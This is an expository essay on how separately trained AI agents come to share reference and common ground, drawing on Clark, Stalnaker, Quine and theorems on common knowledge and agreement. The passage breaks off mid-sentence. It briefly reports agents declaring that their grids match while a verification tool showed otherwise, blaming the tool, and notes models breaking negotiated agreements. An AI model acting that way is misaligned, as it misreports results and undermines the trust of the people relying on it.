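# How AI agents trained on different data come to refer to the same things

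## What shared reference and common ground are, and how separate training puts them at risk

Two AI agents share reference when they use an expression to pick out the same object, kind or event. An agent is an AI system that acts and exchanges messages towards a goal, often on a user's behalf. Agents that buy, book or negotiate for different people may run on models from different developers, trained on different text and then given different instructions by the developers' customers. Although both agents write fluent English, they can use the same word to refer to different things.

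Suppose a manufacturer's purchasing agent and a supplier's sales agent agree on "500 units by Friday". In the buyer's catalogue a unit is a single part, but in the supplier's price list it is a box of twelve. The buyer's agent has therefore ordered 500 parts, while the seller's agent has promised 6,000. Both agents' logs show the same agreement for 500 units by Friday, and the price may not reveal the mistake either. At 3 dollars a unit, both agents compute a total of 1,500 dollars, although a part costs 3 dollars by the buyer's definition and 25 cents by the supplier's. Unless one of the agents has some idea of what such a part usually sells for, neither has a reason to question the order, and the mistake goes unnoticed until the lorry arrives.

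### What can differ

Here the agents differ over what a word means. They could also agree on every word but differ over which object a name refers to. For example, "the Leeds warehouse" could mean the new building to a buyer whose firm moved last year and the old one to a seller with an outdated address list. Or both could mean the same building but have different information about it, so that one agent plans a Friday delivery while the other expects the gates to be closed that day. A definition would resolve the confusion over "unit", and a full address would resolve the confusion over the warehouse, but only evidence about the opening hours would settle the disagreement over Friday.

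None of this is a conflict of interest. *Talk is Cheap, Communication is Hard* (2026), a paper on negotiating agents, separates the two in its coding scheme. It uses the label "misaligned mental models" only for pairs whose proposals rest on incompatible assumptions about the task, and excludes pairs that understand the task alike but want the same scarce resources.

The warehouse example makes the line between meaning and fact look firmer than it is. In *Word and Object*, the philosopher W. V. O. Quine (1960) imagined a people who recognise a half-hidden rabbit by a fly that accompanies rabbits. They would sometimes use their word when a visitor who didn't know about the fly would not say "rabbit". Quine argued that no experiment could settle whether the fly is part of the meaning of their word or part of their general knowledge. The seller's agent could likewise be described as having a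 different meaning for "unit", or as having the ordinary meaning plus the information that this supplier packs in twelves. The distinction is still useful in practice for deciding what to check.

### Where the differences come from

A language model learns how people use a word from the text its developer collected. If one model's text includes many wholesale catalogues and another's comes mostly from consumer retail, "unit" will mean a case or a pallet more often in the first model's text. Developers use much of the same public text, so their models are unlikely to differ widely on everyday words. They are more likely to differ on terms specific to a trade, a region or a single firm.

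Each model also has a training cutoff, the date after which its developer added no more text. Cutoffs mostly affect names and facts. If a standards body issued a revision between two models' cutoffs, "the current standard" refers to a different document for each, and the older model's training text contains no sign of the change.

The tokenizer, the program that cuts text into the pieces a model processes, matters less. One tokenizer may cut the part number 40127 into two pieces and another into five, but the agents exchange ordinary text, so the number arrives intact. A model may still handle rare codes less reliably when they are cut awkwardly. Later tuning, in which developers adjust a model with examples and ratings of good behaviour, can change how the model interprets a vague request by default and whether it asks for clarification before acting.

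Each operator also supplies private instructions and documents. These cause the whole error in the case of the 500 units, because two copies of one model could make it just as easily if one had the buyer's catalogue and the other had the supplier's price list. Separate training adds a difference in defaults. When the documents don't cover something, separately trained models may not fill the gap in the same way, as two copies of one model tend to do.

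*Why do AI agents communicate in human language?* (2025), a theoretical paper, makes a more sweeping argument. Its premise is that different internal states of a model can produce the same sentence, so a receiver cannot work out the state from the sentence. The paper concludes that errors must accumulate in any system that uses natural language to transfer internal states. The premise is sound, but it also holds for people, since people with different brains can say the same sentence. They mostly manage to communicate because they can agree on what they are talking about without needing a copy of each other's internal states, and because they check their understanding as they go.

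### Common ground

People rely on common ground when they talk. Stalnaker (2002), in *Common Ground*, defined a proposition as common ground in a group if all members accept it for the purposes of the conversation, all believe that all accept it, all believe that all believe that all accept it, and so on. This endless series makes the idea close to common knowledge, a formal notion in logic and economics.

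To accept a proposition is to treat it as true for some reason, and belief is only the simplest such reason. In one of Stalnaker's examples, Alice tells Bob that the man drinking a martini is a philosopher. Bob knows that the glass holds Perrier, but he can accept the description because he can tell which man she means and the drink doesn't matter to the conversation. The two then share reference through a description that Bob believes to be false.

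Agents can hold the same information without having common ground. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Common Ground in Pragmatics* (2024) illustrates this with Betty, who will be in town tomorrow. If she emails Fred and Barney separately, both know she will be there, but neither can count on the other knowing. If she sends one message to both, each can count on it. The same entry describes a rival account that builds common ground from normative states, such as commitments, instead of mental ones. That account may suit readers who doubt that software has beliefs, because it depends on what each agent may hold the other to.

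A speaker presupposes whatever they believe to be common ground, and that belief can be wrong. Stalnaker calls a context defective when the participants' beliefs about the common ground are not all correct, and he points out that all of them may fail to notice. In the order for 500 units, the context is defective and neither agent notices. One presupposes single parts, the other presupposes boxes, and each proceeds as if the other presupposed the same. *Cross-Disciplinary Taxonomy and Modeling of Misunderstanding Generation, Amplification, and Detection* (2026) uses "common-ground overestimation" for proceeding as though knowledge were shared when it is not, and "referential misalignment" for attaching one expression to different referents. In the order, the overestimation comes first and allows the misalignment.

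People have two sources of common ground, according to the Open Encyclopedia of Cognitive Science. Communal common ground comes from belonging to the same community, so one doctor can say "myocardial infarction" to another without explaining it. Personal common ground comes from experiences that particular people have shared, including earlier conversations. The entry argues that chatbots have little of either, since they have no biography and the only community that English-speaking chatbots share with people is "English speakers".

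Two agents that meet for the first time are in a similar position. Each may have learned both wholesalers' and shoppers' usage, and neither can tell which the other will follow. Clark and Schaefer (1989), in *Contributing to Discourse*, observed that the presuppositions of people in conversation vary, "though usually not too drastically". Training on human text probably gives agents much of this similarity, but a single line in a private price list can undo it.

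### Conversational grounding

Conversational grounding is checking and confirming that a message was understood well enough to go on. Clark and Brennan (1991), in *Grounding in Communication*, divide each contribution to a conversation into a presentation, in which the speaker says something, and an acceptance, in which the partner gives evidence of understanding. The contribution is complete once the speaker can take that evidence as sufficient. If something goes wrong, a repair comes between the two. In their main example, Alan asks Barbara whether she and her husband have a car. She replies "have a car?", he says "yeah", and only then does she answer no. Her query is the repair, and although Alan has already uttered his question, he doesn't succeed in asking it until the repair is over.

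Clark and Brennan distinguish four states a listener may be in: not having noticed the utterance, having noticed it, having heard it correctly, and having understood what the speaker meant. Both agents in the parts order had received every character correctly, but they went on as if they had also understood what was meant.

Understanding is never perfect, so people aim to meet the grounding criterion, a mutual belief that the partners have understood well enough for current purposes. "About 500 units" may be precise enough for a sales forecast but far too vague for a purchase order. Partners can also require different levels of understanding. For example, a father may keep checking whether his five-year-old has understood the instructions for a game long after the child is satisfied.

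Under the principle of least collaborative effort, people try to reach the criterion with as little joint work as possible, from the start of a contribution to its acceptance. Speakers therefore often offer a rough description and let their partner help fix it, because composing a perfect one alone would take longer. The amount of work also depends on the medium. A nod takes no effort face to face, but in email every change of speaker is slow, so people try to do more in each turn.

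Software agents can send another message with little effort, but a wrong delivery does just as much harm, so on this principle they should check more than people do. However, they do not always use a check well when they have one. In an example from *PARLEY* (2026), a set of cooperative puzzles for language models, two agents declared that their grids "perfectly match" while a verification tool still showed a difference, and they attributed the discrepancy to the tool.

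The kind of check also matters. People confirm telephone numbers and addresses by repeating the words back. In British calls to directory enquiries, callers did this for over 70 per cent of the numbers the operators gave them. To confirm which person or object is meant, people often offer a different description, as when one speaker mentions a young gentleman from the park and the other asks whether that is Joe Wright. An agent that answers "500 units, confirmed" only repeats the words back, which confirms the number but not what "units" means. Asking "So that is 6,000 parts, in 500 boxes?" would have exposed the error.

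### From long descriptions to short labels

*Referring as a collaborative process* (Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs, 1986) reports the best-known experiment on how two people settle what to call something. Eight pairs of Stanford students sat at tables with an opaque screen between them. Each student had the same twelve cards showing tangram figures, abstract shapes that have no established names. One student, the director, had the cards in a target order and had to explain to the other, the matcher, how to put the matcher's cards in the same order. Each pair did this six times, with the cards reshuffled between rounds.

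Directors used an average of 41 words per figure in the first round and 8 in the sixth. Their speaking turns fell from 3.7 per figure to about one. One director first said that a figure "looks like a person who's ice skating" with two arms stuck out in front, shortened this over the next rounds, and ended with "the ice skater". Pairs misplaced only 2 per cent of the figures.

Having fewer cards left to confuse does not seem to explain the shorter descriptions by itself. In the first round, directors used about 4.6 fewer words with each position. In the sixth round, the number of remaining cards fell just as fast, but the decline was only 0.4 words per position. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs argue that by then the pairs were using descriptions they had already accepted together. They also cite earlier work by Krauss and Weinheimer, in which speakers shortened their phrases only if the listener could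 talk back. Researchers have since given language models the same kind of task.

"The ice skater" is an example of a conceptual pact, a temporary agreement between two particular partners on what to call something. A convention is a lasting pairing of form and meaning shared by a whole community, such as "dog" among English speakers. The difference matters when partners change. If an agent agrees with one customer that "unit" means a box, then assumes the same meaning with the next customer, it is treating a pact as a convention. The new customer took no part in the agreement and has no record of it.

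### Why success does not prove shared reference

The experimenters compared the students' two arrangements after every round, a check that most conversations lack. Usually the only sign that people understand each other is that the conversation continues smoothly. Clark and Wilkes-Gibbs note that a partner who continues may have misunderstood without realising it, or may be pretending to understand.

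Quine imagines a linguist working on an unknown language with no dictionary or interpreter. A rabbit runs past and a native says "gavagai". The linguist writes down "rabbit", tries the word on other occasions, and finds that the native assents whenever a rabbit is there and dissents when none is. But wherever there is a rabbit, there is also an undetached part of a rabbit and a brief stage in a rabbit's life, so the native would have assented on exactly the same occasions if "gavagai" applied to one of those.

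Pointing does not help, because pointing at the rabbit also means pointing at its parts and stages. Asking whether this is the same gavagai as that one does not help either, because the linguist must first translate "same", and a suitable change in that translation will make any of the readings fit the answers. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Indeterminacy of Translation and Radical Interpretation*, Quine concludes that there is no fact about which reading is right, a stronger claim than that the fact is hard to discover.

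We need not follow Quine that far. His linguist settles on "rabbit" by assuming that the native is enough like other people to have a short word for whole rabbits, and a similar assumption seems fair for agents trained on human writing. The practical danger is a milder version of Quine's problem, in which two readings agree in every case so far but differ in the next. If the buyer's first ten orders were for pumps that the supplier ships one to a box, all ten deliveries were correct whether "unit" meant an item or a box. The eleventh order, for brackets packed in twelves, is the first in which the two readings could lead to different deliveries. Unlike Quine's linguist, the buyer can then settle the matter by counting the brackets.

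In simulations, *Successful Misunderstandings* (2025) found whole populations of agents that learned to coordinate at a high level while interpreting the same signals differently. When these agents met new partners, they could not learn to coordinate with them. Their earlier success had depended on partners whose habits had developed alongside their own.

### Kinds of evidence

Several kinds of evidence bear on whether separately trained agents can do better. Theorems show what follows from stated assumptions, and their usefulness depends on how well real agents meet those assumptions. Simulations show what can happen among simple learners. Experiments that connect separately trained models, and methods that match one vocabulary to another, can show how much two systems have in common before they communicate. Dialogue experiments show whether agents use what they have in common, but the result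 depends on the partner. A model talking to a copy of itself has a partner with the same defaults, so its success is weak evidence that it would succeed with an unfamiliar model. Records of agent teams at work document real failures, but seldom in enough detail to show whether the cause was a difference in the agents' training or in their documents.

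## Theorems on common knowledge and agreement

Common knowledge is similar to Stalnaker's common ground but stricter, because its endless series is built from knowledge rather than acceptance and belief. Logicians and computer scientists have proved when messages can create it, and their results bear directly on reference. Fagin, Halpern and colleagues (1996), in *Common knowledge revisited*, give the example of Ann asking Bob "What did you think of the movie?" after the two have watched *Monkey Business*. Ann must know that Bob knows which film she means, Bob must know that Ann knows this, and so on. Strictly, the question works only if it is common knowledge which film "the movie" refers to. Ann and Bob can rely on having watched the film together, but two agents that have only ever exchanged messages have no such event to rely on.

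### Levels of knowledge

Halpern and Moses (1990), in *Knowledge and Common Knowledge in a Distributed Environment*, worked out the definitions for networks of computers. Each agent has a history, made up of its starting information and the messages it has sent and received. An agent knows a fact if the fact holds in every situation that would have given the agent the same history. This involves no claim about awareness, so it applies to software as it stands. If K₁φ means that agent 1 knows the fact φ, then for a group of n agents:

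- Everyone knows φ: Eφ = K₁φ and K₂φ and … and Kₙφ.
- Everyone knows that everyone knows φ: E²φ = E(Eφ). Each higher level puts another E in front.
- φ is common knowledge: Cφ = Eφ and E²φ and E³φ and so on, with no last term.

A task can fail if the group's knowledge is one level too low. In the muddy children puzzle, Alice and Bob both have muddy foreheads, and each can see the other's forehead but not their own. Both therefore know that at least one of them is muddy. But Alice doesn't know that Bob knows this, because she might be clean, and then he would see no mud. Their father now announces that at least one of them is muddy and asks whether either can tell if it is them. Both say no. If Alice were clean, Bob would have said yes, so she concludes that she is muddy. Bob reasons the same way, and when the father asks again, both say yes. They already knew what the father announced, but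 hearing it together raised their knowledge from E (everyone knows it) to E² (everyone knows that everyone knows it) and beyond. If he had whispered the same sentence to each child without the other noticing, it would not have helped.

### The coordinated attack

Two levels of knowledge are enough for two muddy children. Halpern and Moses use an older puzzle to show that some tasks need every level. In the puzzle, two divisions of an army are camped on hills on either side of an enemy. They win if both attack at once, but a division that attacks alone loses. The generals have no plan yet and can communicate only by messengers, whom the enemy may capture. Neither general will attack unless he is sure that the other will too.

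General A sends General B the message "Let's attack at dawn", and it arrives. B now knows the plan, but A doesn't know that B knows. B sends an acknowledgement, which also arrives, so A knows that B knows. But B doesn't know whether the acknowledgement arrived, and A wouldn't attack without it. A could acknowledge the acknowledgement, but then A wouldn't know whether that message arrived. Each delivered message adds at most one level of knowledge.

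No number of acknowledgements is enough. Suppose some plan did work, and take the smallest number of delivered messages with which it works. The sender of the last message attacks without learning whether it arrived. Since the generals only ever attack together, the receiver must attack even if the message is lost. The plan would therefore work with one fewer delivered message, which contradicts the assumption that the number was the smallest. The number can't be zero either, because B would then never have heard of the plan.

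Halpern and Moses attribute the generals' failure to coordinate to a lack of common knowledge. If a protocol guarantees that the generals attack only together, then a general who attacks knows that both are attacking. So whenever both attack, both know it. Because this always holds under the protocol, both also know that both know it, and so on without end. A guaranteed joint attack therefore requires common knowledge of the attack. Halpern and Moses then prove that where any message may fail to arrive, a fact becomes common knowledge only if it would have become so with no messages delivered at all. For example, two agents with a shared clock have common knowledge at five o'clock that it is five o'clock, but this knowledge comes from the clock, not from messages. Since the generals would not attack without messages, any protocol that guarantees they attack only together is one under which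 they never attack, even if every message arrives.

Fagin and colleagues cite a proof that in a system with finitely many states, common knowledge amounts to E^k for some large enough k. It remains just as unattainable in such a system, so the infinite definition is not the cause.

Guaranteed delivery alone doesn't produce common knowledge either. Suppose that every message arrives either at once or after exactly one second, and that both agents know this. After sending a message, Alice must wait one second to be sure that Bob has it. Bob doesn't know when she sent it, so he must wait one second after receiving it to be sure that she is sure. Each further level of "Alice knows that Bob knows" takes another second, so the agents never reach common knowledge. The same is true if the uncertainty is only a nanosecond. But if the agents share a clock and the message includes its sending time,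 they reach every level together one second after that time, and the message's arrival becomes common knowledge.

### The email game

Ariel Rubinstein's *The Electronic Mail Game* (1989) showed that players can get stuck in the same way as the generals even if they are willing to take risks instead of insisting on certainty. Two players each choose A or B. The situation is usually ordinary but occasionally special. Both players gain 1 if they both choose A in the ordinary situation or both choose B in the special one. A player who chooses B alone loses 2 in either situation. Otherwise, players neither gain nor lose anything. Only the first player sees which situation it is. If it is special, the first player's computer emails the second player's, and the two computers automatically keep replying to each other until a message is lost. If each message has a 1 per cent chance of being lost,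 an exchange averages about a hundred messages. Each player sees how many messages their own computer has sent, and then chooses A or B.

If the first player chooses A in the ordinary situation, as seems sensible, then both players will choose A whatever the count. A second player who has received nothing is probably in the ordinary situation, so A is the better choice. If the first player has sent one message and had no reply, either the message was lost, with probability 0.01, or it arrived and the reply was lost, with probability 0.99 × 0.01 = 0.0099. The first case is slightly more likely, at 50.25 per cent, and in that case the second player has received nothing and chooses A. Choosing B would bring the first player at most 0.4975 − 2 × 0.5025 on average, a loss of about 0.51, so the first player also chooses A. The same calculation then applies to a second player who has sent one reply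 and heard no more, and so on for every higher count. Rubinstein found it hard to imagine that a real player who saw a count of 17 would still refuse to choose B.

### Weaker states that often suffice

People and computers coordinate every day, so they must manage with less than common knowledge. Fagin and colleagues offer two explanations. First, the impossibility depends on how finely we measure time. If milliseconds don't matter to a task, we can treat a message as reaching everyone in the same step, and common knowledge is attainable on that coarser scale. Second, most tasks don't need perfect simultaneity. A fact is time-bounded common knowledge if, within a window of fixed length, everyone comes to know both the fact and that it is time-bounded common knowledge. It is eventual common knowledge if everyone comes to know, with no time limit, both the fact and that it is eventual common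 knowledge. Whether a message produces the time-bounded or the eventual kind depends on the channel.

| Channel | What a delivered message gives | What the agents can then do |
|---|---|---|
| Any message may go missing | One more level of knowledge at most | Act together with high probability, but with no guarantee |
| Every message arrives, with no time limit | Eventual common knowledge that it was sent | Guarantee that if one acts, the other will at some point |
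| Every message arrives within a fixed time | Time-bounded common knowledge that it was sent | Guarantee that both act within that time of each other |
| As above, with a shared clock and the sending time in the message | Common knowledge, once the fixed time has passed | Guarantee that both act at the same moment |

A purchasing agent and a sales agent rarely need to act at the same moment. If their messages always arrive within a minute, time-bounded common knowledge is enough for them to arrange a Friday delivery.

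For channels that lose messages, Dov Monderer and Dov Samet replaced certainty with a probability in *Approximating Common Knowledge with Common Beliefs* (1989). A fact is common p-belief if everyone believes it with probability at least p, everyone believes with probability at least p that everyone does so, and so on. In the email game, for any p of one half or more, the players never reach common p-belief that the situation is special, because the player waiting for a reply always thinks it slightly more likely that their own last message was lost than that the reply was.

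The players would have done better with fewer emails. If both know that there will be one email and no reply, then once it arrives, the receiver is certain that the situation is special and the sender is 99 per cent sure that the receiver knows. Each can work out what the other believes, so the special situation is common 0.99-belief. Both can choose B, and the sender's average gain is 0.99 − 0.01 × 2 = 0.97. If the receiver sends a single confirmation, the sender can avoid B when none arrives, and the receiver bears the 1 per cent risk instead. So on an unreliable channel, a confirmation gives common p-belief, where p is its chance of arriving, provided that both sides know it is the last message.

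In all these results, the agents learn that a message was sent or received, and the theorems assume that they already agree on what it means. Even if it were common knowledge that both sides wrote "500 units", the buyer's agent would not learn from this that the supplier's units are boxes of twelve.

### Aumann's theorem and the cost of agreement

A second group of theorems concerns opinions. In 1976 the economist Robert Aumann proved that two agents with a common prior cannot "agree to disagree". If they start from the same probabilities, update them correctly on what each has learned, and have common knowledge of each other's current probabilities for some event, those probabilities are equal. Neither agent needs to know the other's evidence.

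In the proof, each agent's information divides the possible states of the world into cells of states that the agent cannot tell apart. Whatever is common knowledge corresponds to a set of states made up of whole cells for both agents. If the first agent assigns an event a probability of 0.3 in each of its cells inside that set, then the prior probability of the event, given the whole set, is also 0.3. The second agent's probability must also be 0.3, because both agents have the same prior and the second agent's cells fill the same set.

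For example, suppose a shipment will be late if and only if the port is on strike and the warehouse is empty, and that these are independent events, each with a probability of one half. The buyer's agent knows that there is a strike, and the seller's agent knows that the warehouse is empty, so each gives lateness a probability of one half. When the buyer's agent announces this figure, the seller's agent infers that there is a strike, because otherwise the buyer's agent would have said zero. The seller's agent then announces a probability of 1, and the buyer's agent infers that the warehouse is empty and also moves to 1. They agree without mentioning strikes or warehouses, but each had to know what the other would have said in every possible situation, and both had to mean the same thing by "late".

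The theorem gives no limit on how long such a conversation takes. In *The Complexity of Agreement*, Aaronson proves a limit for two agents who take turns announcing their current estimates of a quantity between 0 and 1. However much each agent knows, their estimates come within ε of each other with probability at least 1−δ after at most 1/(δε²) messages. The proof tracks the average of the squared estimate. As long as the agents disagree by more than ε with probability at least δ, each message raises this average by more than δε². Since the average cannot exceed 1, this can happen at most 1/(δε²) times.

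With ε = δ = 0.1, each step contributes more than 0.001, so the limit is 1,000 messages. This figure is exact only if each message carries a number to unlimited precision. For short messages, the limit is still on the order of 1/(δε²), but it includes a large constant factor. When each message uses two bits to indicate only whether the sender's estimate is high, low or in the middle compared with what an outside listener would expect, Aaronson's proof gives a limit of 3,072/(δε²), or just over 3 million messages. Aaronson did not try to reduce the constant. Both figures are upper limits, and a conversation may need far fewer messages. In one constructed case, announcing estimates in turn takes almost 1/ε² messages, while a different protocol needs only two.

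The probability 1−δ is also calculated from the agents' own prior. If that prior is badly wrong about the world, the agents can be confident that they will agree and still fail to. Aaronson's procedure for agents with limited computing power takes time exponential in 1/(δ³ε⁶), a quantity that equals a billion when ε = δ = 0.1. Aaronson accepts that the procedure is not practical.

### Agreement without a common prior

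Separately trained agents have no obvious reason to share a prior. Nayebi (2025), in *Barriers and Pathways to Human-AI Alignment*, drops that assumption for groups of people and AI systems. In what Nayebi calls ⟨M,N,ε,δ⟩-agreement, N agents have to agree on M tasks. For each task they must bring their estimates within ε of each other with a probability above 1−δ, and each agent calculates its estimate from its own prior. Fully rational agents with unlimited computing power can do this, whatever priors they begin with, after a number of messages on the order of

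MN²D + M³N⁷/(ε²δ²),

where D is the number of possible states in the largest task.

For two agents and one task, this bound reduces to the order of D + 1/(ε²δ²). At ε = δ = 0.1, the second term is 10,000, ten times Aaronson's figure before constants. The first term is the more serious change, because Aaronson's bound did not depend on the number of states. A task described by 20 yes-or-no facts has about a million states, and one described by 40 has about a trillion. The bound also grows steeply with the number of tasks and agents. Doubling the tasks multiplies the second term by 8, and doubling the agents multiplies it by 128.

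A better protocol might improve on this upper bound, but Nayebi also proves a lower bound that rules out a general shortcut when the number of tasks or agents is exponentially large. Agents with limited computing power and noisy messages face a further exponential slowdown. Separate theorems address how long a single message has to be when priors differ. Although Nayebi's agents may disagree about how likely each state is, each knows what information the others would have in every state, so they know how to interpret one another's messages from the start.

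### When agents read a sentence differently

Aumann's theorem is about events, but agents exchange sentences. *Ambiguous Language and Differences in Beliefs* (Halpern and Kets, 2012) shows that agents can agree to disagree, even with a common prior, when each has its own rule for which states make a sentence true.

Suppose a lorry will reach the buyer's warehouse on Friday, at either noon or nine in the evening. The buyer's agent and the seller's agent both know this and consider the two times equally likely, and neither has any private information. Each is asked how likely it is that the sentence "The goods will arrive by Friday" is true. The buyer's agent takes it to mean before the warehouse closes on Friday afternoon, which happens only if the lorry comes at noon, so it reports 1/2. The seller's agent takes it to mean before Friday is over, which happens either way, so it reports 1.

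How the agents interpret these reports depends on whether they know about the second reading. Halpern and Kets distinguish two semantics, or ways of working out which sentences about belief are true. In one, called innermost scope, each agent's belief is judged by that agent's own reading. The sentences "the seller's agent gives this a probability of 1" and "the buyer's agent gives this a probability of 1/2" are then both true for both agents. It is common belief that the two probabilities differ, which Aumann's theorem would rule out if the agents shared a reading. But the agents give the same probability to the lorry coming at noon, and differ only in how they read "by Friday".

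In outermost scope, each agent interprets everyone's beliefs using its own reading and doesn't suspect that there is another. The buyer's agent believes it is common belief that the probability is 1/2, while the seller's agent believes it is common belief that the probability is 1. To each agent, the language seems unambiguous and Aumann's theorem seems to hold. This resembles the order for 500 units, where both sides thought they agreed and saw no reason to ask questions.

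Comparing the numbers might expose the problem, but it could also make things worse. Suppose the buyer's agent thinks the seller's agent may have private information, and follows Aumann's reasoning. When it hears "1", it concludes that the seller's agent has learned that the lorry is coming at noon, and raises its own figure to 1. Both agents now report the same number, and the buyer's agent is now certain of something that has only an even chance of being true.

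Aaronson dismisses ambiguity as an objection to Aumann's theorem, arguing that people with a common prior would also share probabilities for all the ways of parsing an ambiguous sentence. That reply works if the agents treat each other's reading as an unknown fact to be learned from the conversation. It doesn't help an agent that has never considered a second reading. An agent working from a private price list that defines "unit" may well never have considered another meaning.

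The amount of ambiguity limits the disagreement. Suppose the states in which two agents read a sentence differently have a total probability of 0.05. Halpern and Kets prove that, under innermost scope, it cannot then be common belief that the agents' probabilities for the sentence differ by more than 0.05. The proof assumes that common belief cannot rule out any state. In the lorry example, the readings differ only for the evening arrival, which has a probability of 1/2, and the reported probabilities also differ by 1/2. A rare discrepancy in meaning therefore produces only a small gap in the reported probabilities, so it is hard to notice even if it eventually causes a lot of damage.

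We can redescribe every case of this kind as one in which the agents share a language but have different priors. We make two copies of each state, one for the buyer's agent and one for the seller's. In the buyer's copies, both agents use "by Friday" to mean before closing time, and in the seller's copies, both use it to mean before midnight. Each agent puts all its probability on its own copies. They still report 1/2 and 1, and every other sentence about their beliefs has the same truth value as before. This removes the ambiguity but also the common prior, because the agents now give positive probability to entirely different states.

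Different priors cannot always be replaced by a common prior and different readings of the same words. In Halpern and Kets's counterexample, a first agent knows whether p is true, a second gives p a probability of 2/3, and a third gives it 3/4. The second and third are both certain that p is true exactly when the first agent believes it. Under innermost scope, everyone judges the sentence "the first agent believes p" by the first agent's reading, so it refers to the same event for all of them. A common prior gives that event a single probability, but it would have to be 2/3 to match the second agent's beliefs and 3/4 to match the third's. The second and third agents therefore disagree about the world in a way that differences in vocabulary cannot explain.

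Crescenzi (2022), in *Coordination through ambiguous language*, uses the same logic to connect ambiguity with joint action. In one example, there are four equally likely temperatures. Ann counts the first and second as extreme, while Bob counts the first and third. Each learns only whether the temperature is extreme by their own definition. If it is the first, both learn that it is "extreme". But Ann knows it could equally be the second, which Bob doesn't count as extreme, so she sees only a 50 per cent chance that Bob also believes it is "extreme". They therefore have the first level of shared belief but not the second, as after a general's first message, even though no message has been lost.

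Crescenzi's agents also agree publicly on instructions of the form "on this signal, do that". If they share one reading of the signals and each takes the action it expects to gain most from, they reach a correlated equilibrium, where neither can gain by ignoring its instruction and both have the same beliefs about how often each pair of actions occurs. If their readings can differ, the theorem guarantees only a subjective correlated equilibrium, where each agent expects no gain from ignoring its instruction, but their beliefs about those frequencies may differ. In the simplest case, two players gain 1 each for matching their actions and nothing otherwise. The first player reads a different signal in each of two equally likely states and changes its action accordingly, while the second reads the same signal in both and never changes its action. Both players expect to match every time, but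 if each follows the instruction for the signal it reads, they match only half the time.

### What carries over to real agents

The impossibility results carry over best to AI agents. Halpern and Moses assume only that what an agent knows depends on its history and that known facts are true, so the results hold however capable the model is. Language models usually pick their words partly at random. Halpern and Moses formally treat the generals' problem only for protocols without random choices, but they note that the results extend to random protocols. However, these theorems rule out only guarantees, and most interactions between agents can tolerate a small risk.

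The theorems on reaching agreement assume much more about the agents. In Aaronson's illustration of a result from the economist Robin Hanson, if Bob thinks there is a 5 per cent chance of useful quantum computers by 2050, and Alice tells him she thinks it is 90 per cent, she should expect his next estimate to average 90 per cent. Few people would expect that in a real conversation. A language model that writes "90 per cent" may not have calculated the figure from a prior, and it may give a different figure if the question is reworded. The theorems also assume honest reports, but a sales agent can have a reason to shade its estimates, and in negotiation experiments language models have broken agreements they had made.

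Two copies of one model that have been given different documents to read probably come closest to having a common prior, since they start with the same defaults. Aaronson argues that if two people's priors differ, something caused the difference, and before it took effect they had the same prior. We could try extending this argument to separately trained models by treating each model's training text as private evidence added to a shared starting point. But to learn from another agent's estimate, an agent would then need to know what that agent would have concluded from any other training text. Developers seldom publish enough about their data to make this possible, even roughly. Nayebi's theorem does not remove this difficulty, because it drops the common prior but still assumes that agents know what information the others would have in each state.

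The results on ambiguity require less, since they only need to show that a certain kind of failure can occur, not how often. When two agents give different probabilities, these results suggest asking both about something more concrete, such as the chance that the lorry will pass the gate before 17:00. If the gap closes, the agents probably understood the original wording differently. If it remains, they have different priors or different information, or they still interpret the question differently, for example because one of them uses another time zone.

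## Theorems on messages between agents with different expectations

In the theorems on agreement, agents talk until their probabilities are close. An agent ordering a certain bracket from a catalogue only needs its partner to identify that bracket, however unlikely the partner thought the order was. A separate group of theorems gives the number of bits this takes when the two agents have different priors.

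### Entropy and closeness

Suppose two agents have the same catalogue of N items. With no idea which item is coming, they can number the items and send the number, which takes log₂ N bits. For about a million items (2²⁰), this is 20 bits. If buyers order some items far more often than others, the agents can save bits by giving those items shorter codes. The best average length is then close to the entropy of the prior P, which is the sum over all items m of

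P(m) × log₂(1/P(m)).

We write the entropy of a distribution P as H(P). Sixteen equally likely items have an entropy of 4 bits. Huffman coding, a standard method that gives likelier items shorter codes, has an average code length at most one bit above the entropy.

These savings depend on both agents working out the code from the same prior. *Compression without a common prior* (Juba, Kalai and colleagues, 2011) describes a code in which a speaker says the number n to mean the nth most likely thing. This code is about as short as a code can be, but if the listener has one extra item near the top of its ranking, it will misinterpret every number below that point. Huffman coding is also sensitive to small differences between the agents' priors.

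Let P be the sender's prior and Q the receiver's. *Deterministic Compression with Uncertain Priors* (Haramaty and Sudan, 2018) defines P and Q as Δ-close if no item's probability differs between them by more than a factor of 2^Δ. If Δ = 0, the priors are identical. If Δ = 2, the factor is 4, so an item with a probability of 8 per cent in the sender's prior could have between 2 and 32 per cent in the receiver's.

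### A dictionary with many codewords for each item

In the scheme of Juba and colleagues, the agents share a dictionary that gives each item a random codeword of every length (1 bit, 2 bits, and so on). Many items share each short codeword. The receiver looks up the codeword and picks the listed item that is most probable under its own prior Q. The sender doesn't know Q, only that it is Δ-close to the sender's own prior P. It therefore sends the shortest codeword for which the intended item is, under P, more than 2^(2Δ) times as probable as any other item listed there.

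The factor 2^Δ appears twice because the receiver could differ from the sender on both items. The receiver might give the intended item a probability 2^Δ times lower than the sender does, and a rival item a probability 2^Δ times higher. If the sender gives the intended item more than 2^(2Δ) times the probability of the rival, the receiver will still find the intended item more probable.

Here is a small dictionary for Δ = 1, where the sender needs a lead of more than 2 × 2 = 4.

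| Item | Sender's prior | Receiver's prior | 1 bit | 2 bits | 3 bits |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bracket | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0 | 01 | 110 |
| Pump | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0 | 11 | 010 |
| Valve | 0.25 | 0.20 | 1 | 01 | 001 |
| Hose | 0.05 | 0.10 | 1 | 10 | 110 |

Suppose the sender wants the bracket. The codeword 0 also stands for the pump, and this receiver would choose the pump. The codeword 01 also stands for the valve. This receiver would choose the bracket, but the sender can't know that, because another receiver within the allowed factor of 2 might give the valve a probability of 0.5 and the bracket 0.2. The sender therefore sends 110, which also stands for the hose. The sender considers the bracket eight times as likely as the hose, so no receiver within that factor can get it wrong. The scheme saves bits with long lists, but not here, since plain two-bit numbers are enough for four items.

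Suppose the sender wants an item with a probability of 1/16 from the catalogue of a million items, with Δ = 2. This item must be more than 16 times as probable as any other item with the same codeword, so only items with a probability of at least 1/256 count as rivals. At most 240 of the million items can be rivals, because the probabilities of all items except the intended one add up to 15/16. With 8 bits there are 256 possible codewords, so on average fewer than one rival shares the item's codeword, and each further bit halves that average. The sender needs fewer than 10 bits on average.

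In general, an item has fewer than 2^(2Δ)/P(m) rivals, and excluding them takes about log₂(1/P(m)) + 2Δ bits. Averaged over the items, the cost is at most

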